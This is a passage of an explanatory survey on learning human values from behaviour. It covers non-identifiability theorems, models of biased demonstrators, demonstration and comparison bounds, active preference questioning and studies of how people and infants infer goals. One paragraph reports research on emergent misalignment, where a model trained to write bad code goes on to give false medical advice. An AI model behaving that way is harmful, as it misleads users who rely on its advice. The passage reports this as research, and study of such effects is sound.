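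An appendix to their paper illustrates one possible assumption with a poker game. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and will win unless Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely given the cards, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain the call.

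If an observer could inspect the procedure in Alice's head, they might be able to tell her mistakes from her values. One version of the procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. This assumes that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is Alice's estimate of her chances. With a human brain, somebody would first have to find such quantities and work out what they represent. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in real life we could just watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but they add that drawing conclusions that way already relies on many normative assumptions.

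The same problem arises if a machine can influence the person it is learning from. Suppose an advertising system shows someone manipulative adverts and she buys the product. A learner could conclude that she likes the product, or that the adverts made her act against what she wanted. Both explanations fit the purchase, and the learner can only choose between them by assuming something about when people act on their real values.

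Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in 2015. *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, on Arbital, describes an "easy" version of value learning in which the machine has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour. Christiano considers even this version hard, because the machine has to find a better policy than the one it is learning from. A machine can imitate Ana just by predicting what she will do, but to do better than her it has to know which of her actions were mistakes, and more data improves only the predictions.

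### Listing the possible mistakes

One way to supply the missing assumption is to list the mistakes people might make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a learner that allows for false beliefs, such as thinking a closed shop is open, and for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern of impatience that leads people to abandon their own plans. In a simple version, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone with this pattern takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her today. If the same sums are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth $3.23 and $3.44 to her, so she plans to wait for the $110, but when the 30th day arrives she takes the $100 instead.

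Some people foresee that they will give in to temptation and others don't. On the small map Evans and colleagues use, a "naive" walker sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" walker knows that she would give in and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The learner assigns equal prior probability to many combinations of values, beliefs, impatience and noise within fixed limits, then updates them all together. In one test, a person goes to a donut shop twice and to the café once, by the longer route. The learner assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, since the detour can be explained as a way to avoid temptation. A learner that doesn't allow for changes of mind infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the café trip as noise.

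Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people the same question, and 54% (plus or minus 7 percentage points) chose the café. This is consistent with an even split, so it only weakly supports the learner's answer. Their first experiment gave clearer results. In it, 120 people saw evidence that the walker liked the café and then rated explanations for a single trip. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker was giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

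These tests used human judgement as the standard because nobody had the true answer. If the learner and the judges shared a false assumption, the tests would not reveal it. Evans and colleagues call finding another standard a priority. Their method also depends on having the right list of biases, because a learner can mistake the effects of a missing bias for values.

When a learner has a correct model of a person's mistakes, those mistakes can help it infer her values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards and a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist risks the hole to head for the larger reward. A learner with a correct model of her optimism can therefore infer more about her values than it could about a rational person's.

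### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid listing possible biases in advance by training a neural network to act as the planner. They simulated twelve demonstrators on 14 × 14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal. Five had biases: naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, and too much or too little confidence about where a move would lead. The other six were noisy versions of these. In each test, the learner received 8,000 demonstrations.

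All the methods that learned the planner assumed a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough, because in every grid someone who maximises a reward function behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative. Shah and colleagues therefore added a second assumption. In one method, they gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations, which it used to learn the planner. In the other, they assumed the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

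They scored each method by the percentage of the maximum reward that a machine would earn if it planned with the inferred reward function. They also moved the walls and tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions.

| Method | Reward earned, average of all 12 demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
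| Network, assuming a noisily rational demonstrator | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner, assuming an optimal demonstrator | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

For the optimal demonstrator, the method that was worst at predicting actions was the best at inferring the demonstrator's values, and the most accurate predictor was almost useless for this. Several actions are often equally good, which makes it difficult for any method to predict actions with high accuracy. The method without a near-optimal start also scored 2.6% with each of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that it stored everything it learned about them in the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann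 would predict this outcome for a learner with too few assumptions.

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning a demonstrator's biases helps somewhat, but that replacing an exact planner with an approximate network lowers performance by far more than learning the biases raises it. Their detailed results support a narrower conclusion, that a learned planner was worth using when the assumed one was badly wrong. The exact planner did better than the network trained on known rewards for all six demonstrators without noise, even though five of them were biased. It did worse for five of the six noisy demonstrators, and earned only 8.7% with two of the noisy ones. The demonstrators were all simulated, so these figures don't show how well either method would work on people.

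### People who are still learning

Some mistakes go away with experience. A person who has just joined a film service may watch comedies, westerns and documentaries before discovering that she likes thrillers best. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from seeing her choices but not how much she enjoyed each film.

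They first assume only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do well at finding her favourite option by simply guessing that it is whatever she chose last. In the long run, this rule adds almost nothing to her own losses. But no method can guarantee finding out how much she values the other options. Once she watches only thrillers, the observer can no longer tell from her choices whether she finds westerns tolerable or awful.

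The observer can learn more if the viewer keeps choosing according to the noisy choice formula while her estimates of what she likes approach the truth. She then still watches westerns occasionally, and how often she does shows how much less she likes them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover her rewards by averaging her choices over time, because her early misjudgements affect the average less and less.

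The normative assumption here is that the person's mistakes fade quickly enough. This seems reasonable for film tastes, where she gets feedback within two hours. It doesn't hold for the graduate student if she underestimates every paper she writes.

### People who don't look closely

Comparisons have a similar problem if people don't examine the options carefully. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models each comparison as

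log-odds of choosing the first option = default + attention × difference in reward

The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of choosing the first option divided by the probability of choosing the second. The default covers habits such as picking whichever option comes first. The attention term can vary between comparisons. If Ana chooses an option 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2. This could mean full attention (1) and a difference of 2 points, half attention (0.5) and a difference of 4, or no difference and a default of 2. Skalse and colleagues could infer the size of a preference from noisy comparisons because they assumed a known level of attention and a default of zero.

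Xing proves that for any reward function and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the comparisons exactly. This closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, with attention and defaults in the role of the planner. An even split between two answers may mean that they are about equally good, or that one contains a serious flaw that few people noticed. Xing argues that such hidden flaws matter most when people evaluate AI systems.

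Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when most people choose correctly in every comparison. Suppose A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0 points. People choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but choose B over C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The Bradley-Terry model, which assumes equal attention to every comparison, ranks B above A because B's large margin over C raises B's score.

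To look for signs of this in real data, Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If each model had a single score, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons would add up to zero. About 4.2% of the data broke this rule, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone, so no single set of scores explains the votes. But the misfit was small, and it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. It could also have arisen from combining votes from different people on different questions, so it doesn't show that attention was the cause.

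Additional measurements, such as response times, might help. In another dataset that Xing analysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was, but their response times varied with it, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Because the experimenter had set the angles, they could check what a slow response meant. Nobody can check this for values, so a learner would have to assume that a slow answer means a close decision rather than, for example, a confusing question.

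### Asking people about their mistakes

The machine could ask people why they acted as they did. The graduate student would readily explain that she misjudged the work and didn't enjoy staying up, and Ana could say whether she took the long way for the cat or the picture.

The theorem still applies, because speech is behaviour too. A person's policy covers everything she would do, including how she would answer each question, so the indifferent planner can produce her explanations as well as her walks. On that hypothesis, her saying "I misjudged the work" carries no information about what she values. To use it as evidence, the machine has to make the normative assumption that people who describe their mistakes usually know what they wanted and report it honestly.

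This assumption is good in many cases, and much better than none. If the machine accepts the student's explanation, it can rule out the theory that she enjoys working through the night, and it will not delete her draft. The reply therefore offers a useful assumption, though it does not get around the theorem.

The assumption needs more detail before a machine can rely on it, because people's accounts of themselves are not stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of the questions changed how people described their values, and evidence that people have blind spots about their own biases. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about which answer to a decision problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If a machine had asked someone who changed their mind what counted as a mistake, both before and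 after the argument, it would have two sincere but conflicting answers. To choose between them, it would need a further assumption about whether the argument had corrected the person's judgement or merely swayed it.

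## How many examples can a prior save?

If a learner has a good account of Ana's mistakes, such as the noisy choice formula with the right β, it only has to learn what she values. It can measure its remaining uncertainty in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand.

### Counting in bits

A comparison has only two possible results, so it carries at most one bit of information. If 1,024 value systems are equally likely, each comparison can at best halve the number remaining. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, singling out one of them takes at least 10 comparisons.

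A prior saves comparisons by making some value systems more probable than others before the first question. The uncertainty it leaves is called its entropy:

entropy = the sum over all value systems of P × log₂(1 ÷ P)

For 1,024 equally likely value systems, the entropy is 10 bits. A prior that narrows them down to 16 equally likely ones leaves 4 bits, so the learner needs at least 4 comparisons. When the remaining value systems are not equally likely, the entropy is a lower bound only on the average number of comparisons, and learning an unusual person's values can take more than the average.

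In Ana's case, the flat prior over three hypotheses leaves 1.58 bits of uncertainty and the informed prior leaves 1.23. But if she walks the long way for the picture, the informed prior slows the learner down. After her first walk, the learner would have to see her take the long route twice with the cat elsewhere before it favoured the picture, rather than once with the flat prior.

Noise makes every comparison less informative. If Ana picks the better option 88% of the time, her answer carries at most 0.47 bits, so resolving 10 bits takes at least 21 comparisons on average, and resolving 4 bits takes 8 or 9. If she picks it only 73% of the time, the figures rise to about 62 and 25. The prior still saves the same proportion of comparisons. A demonstration can carry more than one bit because she chooses among many possible paths.

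The number of features has a much larger effect. If the learner must choose one of 16 levels for each weight, each feature adds 4 bits. Ten features then take 40 bits, and 1,000 features take 4,000.

### A guarantee for demonstrations

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) worked out how many demonstrations are enough for a machine to perform about as well as the person it learns from. They assume the person's reward is a weighted sum of k known features, where each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

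Any way of behaving produces a total amount of each of the k features over time, with later moments discounted by γ. The person's total reward is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by her weight for that feature. If the machine's totals are close to hers, its reward must also be close to hers, whatever her weights are.

Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It looks for the weights under which the person beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, and then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give her a margin larger than a chosen tolerance ε. The demonstrations serve only to estimate her feature totals, and this many are enough:

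m ≥ 2k ÷ (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k ÷ δ)

With m demonstrations, the machine's total reward falls short of the person's by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of features, k, appears twice in the formula. The k in front is there because errors in the separate totals add up, so each total has to be more precise when there are more of them. The k inside the logarithm is there because more totals mean more chances for one estimate to be badly off.

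For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| Discount factor | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

In both rows, 1,000 features require about 180 times as many demonstrations as 10. The numbers are so large partly because the tolerance is strict. At γ = 0.99, the total reward can reach 100, so a shortfall of 0.1 is a thousandth of the maximum. If the allowed shortfall is a tenth of the maximum instead, the formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations for 10 features and 2.1 million for 1,000, the same ratio as before, whatever the discount factor.

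In practice, Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer demonstrations. They divided a 128 × 128 grid into 64 regions, gave rewards to about a tenth of them, and used one feature per region. With 64 features and otherwise the same settings as in the table's second row, the formula gives about a billion demonstrations. In the experiment, a few were enough to come close to the expert's performance, and the algorithm needed even fewer when they specified which regions had rewards.

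Abbeel and Ng also built a driving simulator with 15 features, and one of the two drove in five styles, including one that hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm imitated each style from a single two-minute drive, which supplied 1,200 moments of behaviour. However, Abbeel and Ng inspected the policies the algorithm had found and picked one themselves.

### Are human values low-dimensional?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the formula to human values. Its author argues that evolution compressed human motivation into a few narrow channels, so that tiny genetic changes could alter behaviour locally. A person's values might then depend on something like 10 numbers instead of 1,000. The author calculates that learning 1,000 numbers would take at least 20 billion demonstrations, which would make value learning hopeless, and that a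 narrow bottleneck would cut this by a factor of about 200.

The post's author thinks the inconsistency of human values may be a sign that machines will find them easier to learn, not harder, as people often claim. Squeezing many goals through a few channels loses information, which would make people inconsistent but also leave less for a machine to learn. The author is confident about the direction of this argument but not the numbers.

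The post's numbers are wrong. Abbeel and Ng proved that a certain number of demonstrations is sufficient, but the post presents that number as necessary, even though its footnote quotes the words "it suffices that". The footnote also wrongly describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance. At γ = 0.99, this second mistake alone makes the result 10,000 times too large.

The direction has better support from research on comparisons. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) cites earlier results that the best error any method can guarantee is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. A learner with no further knowledge therefore needs about 100 times as many comparisons for 1,000 features as for 10 to guarantee the same error.

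Fewer dimensions don't necessarily make a person's values identifiable. Abbeel and Ng guarantee only that the machine will perform well in the environment where it learned, and state that it may never recover the person's reward function. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a newer approach that estimates every reward function compatible with the demonstrations. Knowing the right features would exclude some of these, such as the doorway reward, but it would not distinguish between the cat and the picture.

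The most important assumption is that the learner already knows the features. Abbeel and Ng remark that the true reward for driving might be easy to state in English, for example as "personal happiness". That would be a single feature, but nobody knows how to calculate it from the cars' positions. If evolution did leave people with ten channels of motivation, a learner would still have to learn how each situation affects each channel. The post's author accepts that getting this mapping wrong could be fatal.

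### A short list of numbers or a short description?

One commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites emergent misalignment as evidence that a very small part of a language model captures its understanding of morality. A model trained to misbehave in one narrow way, such as writing bad code, may start misbehaving in other ways, such as giving false medical advice. Often one or a few directions in the model's internal activity control this change.

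Another commenter objects that a direction can be simple even when the concept it points to is complex. A model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction works because the rest of the model already contains knowledge of elephants. On this view, the number of directions in a trained model doesn't show how many examples a mind would need to learn about goodness in the first place.

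The first commenter agrees that the model's idea of goodness lies in the weights that the direction activates, but replies that those weights take up limited space. A model with 8 billion parameters stores everything it has learned, including its idea of goodness, in about 8 gigabytes. The commenter also guesses that fewer than ten directions would explain most of the variation in how people rank actions.

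Eight gigabytes is 64 billion bits, so this limit is little help to someone hoping to learn values from a few comparisons at one bit each. The objection seems right about a learner that starts from nothing, but a learner that already has concepts such as kindness and harm may need only a few numbers from Ana, such as how much weight she gives to each. So the low-dimensional argument could be right about what remains to be learned about one person, if a prior supplies the features.

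Another comment questions the role of evolution. Even if the brain's built-in reward signals are fairly simple, a person learns from a lifetime of complicated experience, and the resulting values can be much more complicated than the signals. The post cites researcher Steven Byrnes's estimate that the innate part of the system would take thousands of lines of pseudocode. So a genetic bottleneck wouldn't by itself show that adult values are simple, though psychologists' evidence about basic motives might.

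### When only a few features matter

A learner may know that few features matter without knowing which ones. This assumption is called sparsity. Yao and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a smartphone, who may care about the price, the camera and the interface but hardly at all about where it was made.

Suppose a learner has to place the weight of each of 1,000 features at one of 16 levels. That takes 4,000 bits. If the learner already knows that only 10 of the features matter, but not which ones, it needs 118 bits. The 10 weights take 40 bits, and finding the right 10 features among about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets takes another 78. A prior that also named the 10 features would leave only the 40 bits for the weights.

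Yao and colleagues prove a corresponding result for noisy comparisons. If only k of the d weights differ from zero, the best error that any method can guarantee falls from the order of d/n to the order of

k × log(d ÷ k) ÷ n

For 10 features out of 1,000, k × log(d ÷ k) is about 46, so the learner would need roughly 1/22 as many comparisons to reach the same error. This estimate ignores constant factors, which could change the ratio considerably.

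A method that reaches this rate has to try every possible set of k features, which would take far too long. A practical alternative adds to the learner's objective a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. If a feature barely improves the predictions, the penalty outweighs the improvement and the feature's weight goes to zero. In Bayesian terms, the penalty acts as a prior that most weights are probably close to zero. The learner doesn't have to know k in advance.

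Yao and colleagues prove that this method comes close to the best rate, but only if the features vary separately enough across the comparisons. Ana's cat and picture don't meet this condition. Otherwise, the guaranteed error shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons instead of twice as many.

The main error measure in these theorems has a similar limitation. It averages the squared error in reward differences over the pairs the person compared, so it does not capture errors about any feature that never varied among those pairs, such as the scorpion in the bedroom.

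Yao and colleagues also tested the penalty on two sets of human judgements about text, using features from language models. The penalty improved accuracy by at least 3% when they trained only the last layer of a model with 2,048 features, and by 0.9% when they trained the whole model. These gains are useful but much less dramatic than a 22-fold saving, perhaps because a language model's features don't correspond neatly to what people care about.

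### How many dimensions do preferences have?

The same experiment shows roughly how many features mattered. On one dataset, the learner kept about 90 of the 2,048 features (4.5%) after 800 comparisons and about 150 (7.5%) after 3,200. The other dataset gave similar figures. The count would be expected to rise with more data, since the experimenters weaken the penalty as data accumulate, so neither number is a fixed dimension of human preferences.

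Counting individual features could also overstate the number, because one human concern may be spread over many features of a language model. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for combinations of features instead in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They took 550,000 pairs of answers in which a person or an AI model had preferred one. For each pair, they subtracted a language model's internal representation of the rejected answer from its representation of the preferred one.

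Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. This gives 2,048 directions for the smaller of their two main models and 4,096 for the larger. Luo and colleagues used each of the first 100 directions as a separate reward function and tested how well it predicted preferences on new data.

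The first direction did best overall. With the smaller model, it predicted 73.5% of preferences on a general benchmark, compared with 73.3% for an ordinary reward function trained on the same data. Other directions did better on particular qualities. The tenth, for example, predicted 96.4% of judgements about humour, while the trained reward function predicted 69.0%. Most of the directions that did well were among the first 40.

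These results suggest that a few dozen directions cover much of what the tests measured. They are weaker evidence about human values, for several reasons:

- Luo and colleagues tested only the first 100 directions, so they could not find important ones further down the list.
- They report the best of 100 directions for each quality, some of which had little more than 80 test cases. Among 100 directions that guessed at random, the best would get about 64% right. This can't account for the result on humour, but it could account for some of the smaller gains.
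- The analysis makes very little use of people's choices. It works with products of differences, which stay the same if the preferred and rejected answers swap places. The choices affect the directions only through the average difference, which the method subtracts.

The directions therefore mainly describe how answers differ inside a language model. A concern that rarely distinguishes two chatbot answers would hardly appear in them, even if people cared about it a lot.

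The post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites this work along with *Alignment is Localized*, which it quotes as finding that 4 components reproduce nearly the full effect of preference training on a model. Those components cover about 15% of the variation. They describe how training changed one model, so the 4 isn't a count of human values either.

The post also proposes a more direct test, in which people make many comparisons that bear on their values and researchers measure how well a learner predicts their next choice. If values have about k dimensions, the predictions should stop improving much after between k log k and k² comparisons, up to a constant factor. For k = 10, the author expects this to happen at about 150 comparisons.

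The test would be worth running, but a levelling-off near 150 comparisons could have other causes. Predictions stop improving when the remaining errors come from noise or inattention. They also stop improving early if the questions are too similar, because a survey that varies only three features can't show whether people care about a fourth. The theory also predicts a gradual curve instead of a sharp bend. If the error is proportional to k/n, going from 150 comparisons to 300 would still halve it. A convincing test would need very varied questions and would have to analyze each person's answers separately, since pooling them could hide how people differ.

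### Choosing the questions

The number of comparisons needed also depends on what the learner asks. With 1,024 equally likely value systems, asking about one system at a time would take around 500 questions on average, because almost every answer would be no and each question would provide only about 0.01 bits of information at first. If every question split the remaining systems in half, 10 would be enough.

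A learner can find good questions by calculating how much it expects to learn from each:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew her values

The second term removes the uncertainty that comes from noise. Without it, the learner might keep asking about options the person values equally, since those answers are always hard to predict.

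Suppose the learner with the flat prior has seen Ana take the long route once. Watching the same trip again would give the learner 0.12 bits of information, all about whether she cares only about time. Asking which way she would go if the cat were in another room would give 0.47 bits, because H2 and H3 predict opposite answers.

The number of questions a learner needs is roughly its uncertainty divided by the information per answer, so the savings from a good prior and good questions multiply. Resolving 10 bits at 0.1 bits per answer takes about 100 questions. A prior that leaves 4 bits cuts this to 40, better questions that give 0.4 bits each cut it to 25, and the two together cut it to 10. The savings overlap once little uncertainty remains. With the informed prior, for example, the question about the cat would give only 0.16 bits, because the learner already expects Ana to take the short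 route.

These calculations are easy with three hypotheses but hard with a neural network. The learner has to track which settings of the network's parameters are still plausible. A full record of how the uncertainties in those parameters relate to one another grows with the square of their number, so a million parameters would require a trillion entries. A common workaround is to train several networks separately and ask the questions on which their predictions differ most, but training that many networks takes a lot of computation.

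Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track the uncertainty in far fewer dimensions. They first train the network briefly on a small set of comparisons and record how its parameters change. They then extract a few directions that capture most of the movement and let the network change only along those directions from then on.

The learner keeps a best estimate and a measure of uncertainty within this small space. It uses these to sample possible reward functions, calculates from the samples how much information each available question would provide, asks the most informative one, and updates its estimate with the answer. In tests on simulated control tasks, the method needed no more comparisons than four other ways of tracking uncertainty in neural networks, sometimes needed fewer, and ran much faster.

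The small space is a computational shortcut, not a finding about the dimensions of human values. But it acts as a prior because the learner can't consider any reward function outside it. Good selection also can't make up for a set of questions in which the cat and the picture always change together.

The answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most one bit, but a person can give a fuller answer. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) describes a mushroom-foraging experiment in which the learner received ordinary comparisons, comparisons of individual features, or descriptions of the features that mattered. With error-free answers, the extra detail helped most when only a few features affected the preference. This fits the arithmetic for sparse preferences, where finding the right features took most of the bits. If exactly one of 1,000 features matters to Ana and she knows which one, naming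 it would provide almost 10 bits.

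## How do people work out what others value from so little?

People infer one another's values every day without first collecting thousands of comparisons. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* points out that even one observed action can change an observer's estimate of what someone wants. Human observers face the same ambiguity as machines, so they must be adding something to the evidence. Psychologists have tried to describe this addition precisely enough to compare their descriptions with people's actual judgements.

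### Reasoning backwards from actions

A woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs back the way she came. Perhaps she changed her mind about where to go, or perhaps she just posted a letter and is hurrying to her next errand. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) propose that people explain behaviour like this by inverse planning. On this account, people have a model of how someone's wants and beliefs lead her to act, and they run it in reverse to work out which wants and beliefs would have led her to do what she did.

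The observer's model of planning assumes a principle of rationality, that people tend to get what they want in the most efficient way they know. Every action carries a penalty, and the person follows the noisy choice formula. The observer then applies Bayes' rule. This is IRL used as a model of the human mind. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others "theory of mind", so they call models of this sort Bayesian theory of mind.

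The first experiment by Baker and colleagues shows that people infer a goal from the paths available as well as the path taken. Participants watched animated "aliens" head for one of three marked goals in a room with a wall across it. When the wall was solid, an alien walking around it could equally well have been going to goal A or B. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, participants who saw the alien take the same path thought B much less likely, because an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap.

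Baker and colleagues stress that people's actions don't uniquely determine the goals and beliefs behind them, so inferring these requires strong prior knowledge of what people want and believe. Part of that knowledge is the principle of rationality, the assumption that agents pursue their goals efficiently. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a normative assumption, because no amount of watching an agent could establish that it is true.

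### The student and the food trucks

A student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats at the Korean truck.

Observers conclude that the student likes Mexican food best, although there is no Mexican truck in the scene. Walking past the Korean truck took effort, so he must have hoped for something better. He then chose the Korean truck over the Lebanese one, which leaves only the Mexican truck as the one he hoped for. One short walk is enough for an observer to rank his preferences for the three foods and learn that he had a false belief.

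*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that makes this inference. The student in the model gets some utility from eating at each truck and loses a little utility with each step. He updates his beliefs based on whatever is in his line of sight, and chooses with some noise. The model starts with a roughly flat prior over his tastes and his initial beliefs, and infers both together from his path.

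Sixteen people watched 73 animated scenarios of this kind and rated how much the student wanted each food and what he had initially believed about the far parking spot. The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones. The first simpler model assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, the second assumed that walking took no effort, and the third predicted ratings directly from his movements without representing his mind. The table gives each model's correlation with people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

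| Model | Ratings of desires | Ratings of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model was worse at predicting what people thought the student *wanted* when it left out either false beliefs or the effort of walking. This is good evidence that people infer desires, beliefs and effort together. The evidence from the belief ratings is weaker, because the movement cues predicted them about as well as the full model did. But predictions from the cues required ten weights fitted to people's answers, and they mostly fell into two clusters.

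A high correlation can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The scenarios in the food-truck experiment fell into seven types, and within a type, the full model's predictions about desires had almost no relation to people's ratings. In the 2009 alien experiment, the best inverse-planning model reached a correlation of 0.97, and a simple rule based on recent movement reached 0.96. The difference came mainly from a small group of cases in which the alien's latest steps were ambiguous but its whole path was not.

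The experiment has a more basic limitation for value learning, which the tests by Evans and colleagues shared. The standard is human judgement, and an animated triangle has no real food preferences to check those judgements against. Baker and colleagues also left out 5 of their original 78 scenarios because no rational agent would have behaved that way, so we learn little from the experiment about how people tell a mistake from a preference.

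Observers can infer others' values accurately, at least when the values are simple and the researchers know what they are. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, adults watched virtual agents that had preferences about three features of their environment, such as blue trees and red ground. Afterwards, 99.3% of the participants reported these preferences more accurately than chance. To predict the agents' next moves, though, they combined this knowledge with a cruder record of which actions the agents tended to take.

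### What infants and children can infer

The assumption that people weigh rewards against costs seems to appear very early. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, in *The naïve utility calculus*, propose that children as well as adults expect others to maximise the rewards they get relative to the costs they pay:

utility = reward − cost

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested 80 infants in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*. In the first of three experiments, a cartoon character jumped a low barrier to reach a square but refused to jump a medium one. It jumped a medium barrier to reach a triangle but refused a high one. If the three jumps take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the square must be worth between 1 and 2 units to the character and the triangle between 2 and 3.

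The infants then saw the character choose between the two targets with no barrier. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. Across the three experiments, they looked for 27.0 seconds on average when the character chose the square and 21.6 seconds when it chose the triangle. The character had reached both targets equally often, so the infants couldn't have worked out its preference by counting visits. The other two experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and trenches, which makes it unlikely that the infants were responding to height, distance or speed alone.

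Looking time is an indirect measure, and the effect in each experiment was moderate. But other work supports the idea that infants expect people to avoid needless effort. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked for 10.3 seconds when a character took a needlessly difficult route to its goal and 8.1 seconds when it took an easy one.

How hard an action is, and how rewarding, can also differ from person to person. Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, in *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action*, propose that children take this into account. If a tall girl takes a biscuit from a high shelf, she may be only slightly hungry. If her small brother drags a chair across the kitchen to get one, he really wants it.

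By the age of three or four, children can also learn from what someone could have chosen. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) analyses an experiment by Kushnir and colleagues in which a squirrel puppet took five red discs out of a box of toys. The children then picked the toy they thought Squirrel liked from a red disc and two other toys, and did this twice with different objects. Out of two tries, they chose the same kind of toy as Squirrel an average of 0.96 times when the box held nothing else, 1.29 times when that kind made up half the toys and 1.67 times when it made up 18%.

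The noisy choice formula explains why the rare discs are so informative. Suppose β = 1 and Squirrel either likes all the toys equally or gets 2 extra points from a red disc. This ignores the small change in the box's contents after each pick.

| Red discs in the box | Chance of five red discs if he has no preference | Chance if he prefers red | How much the evidence favours a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
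| 100% | 1 | 1 | not at all |
| 50% | 0.031 | 0.53 | 17 to 1 |
| 18% | 0.0002 | 0.09 | 480 to 1 |

Squirrel does the same thing in all three cases, so a learner that recorded only his actions would miss the difference. If it also recorded his options, it could be nearly certain what he prefers after five picks.

Lucas and colleagues found that a model of this kind matched the children's choices well. They borrowed it from economists, who use it to predict which cars and refrigerators people will buy. The model gives each feature a weight, as in the weighted sum earlier, and its prior makes liking and disliking a feature equally probable. Because the preferences are for features rather than particular objects, they also apply to objects the learner hasn't seen. In another experiment that Lucas and colleagues analyse, two-year-olds who shared someone's taste in toys expected to share her taste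 in new toys, but were less willing to assume this about food.

Children also start by assuming that other people like what they like, which can mislead them. In a study by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then held out a hand and asked for some. Most of the children preferred the crackers. Only 12.5% of the offers by 14-month-olds were broccoli, compared with 69% of the offers by 18-month-olds. When the adult preferred crackers as well, the two age groups did about equally well.

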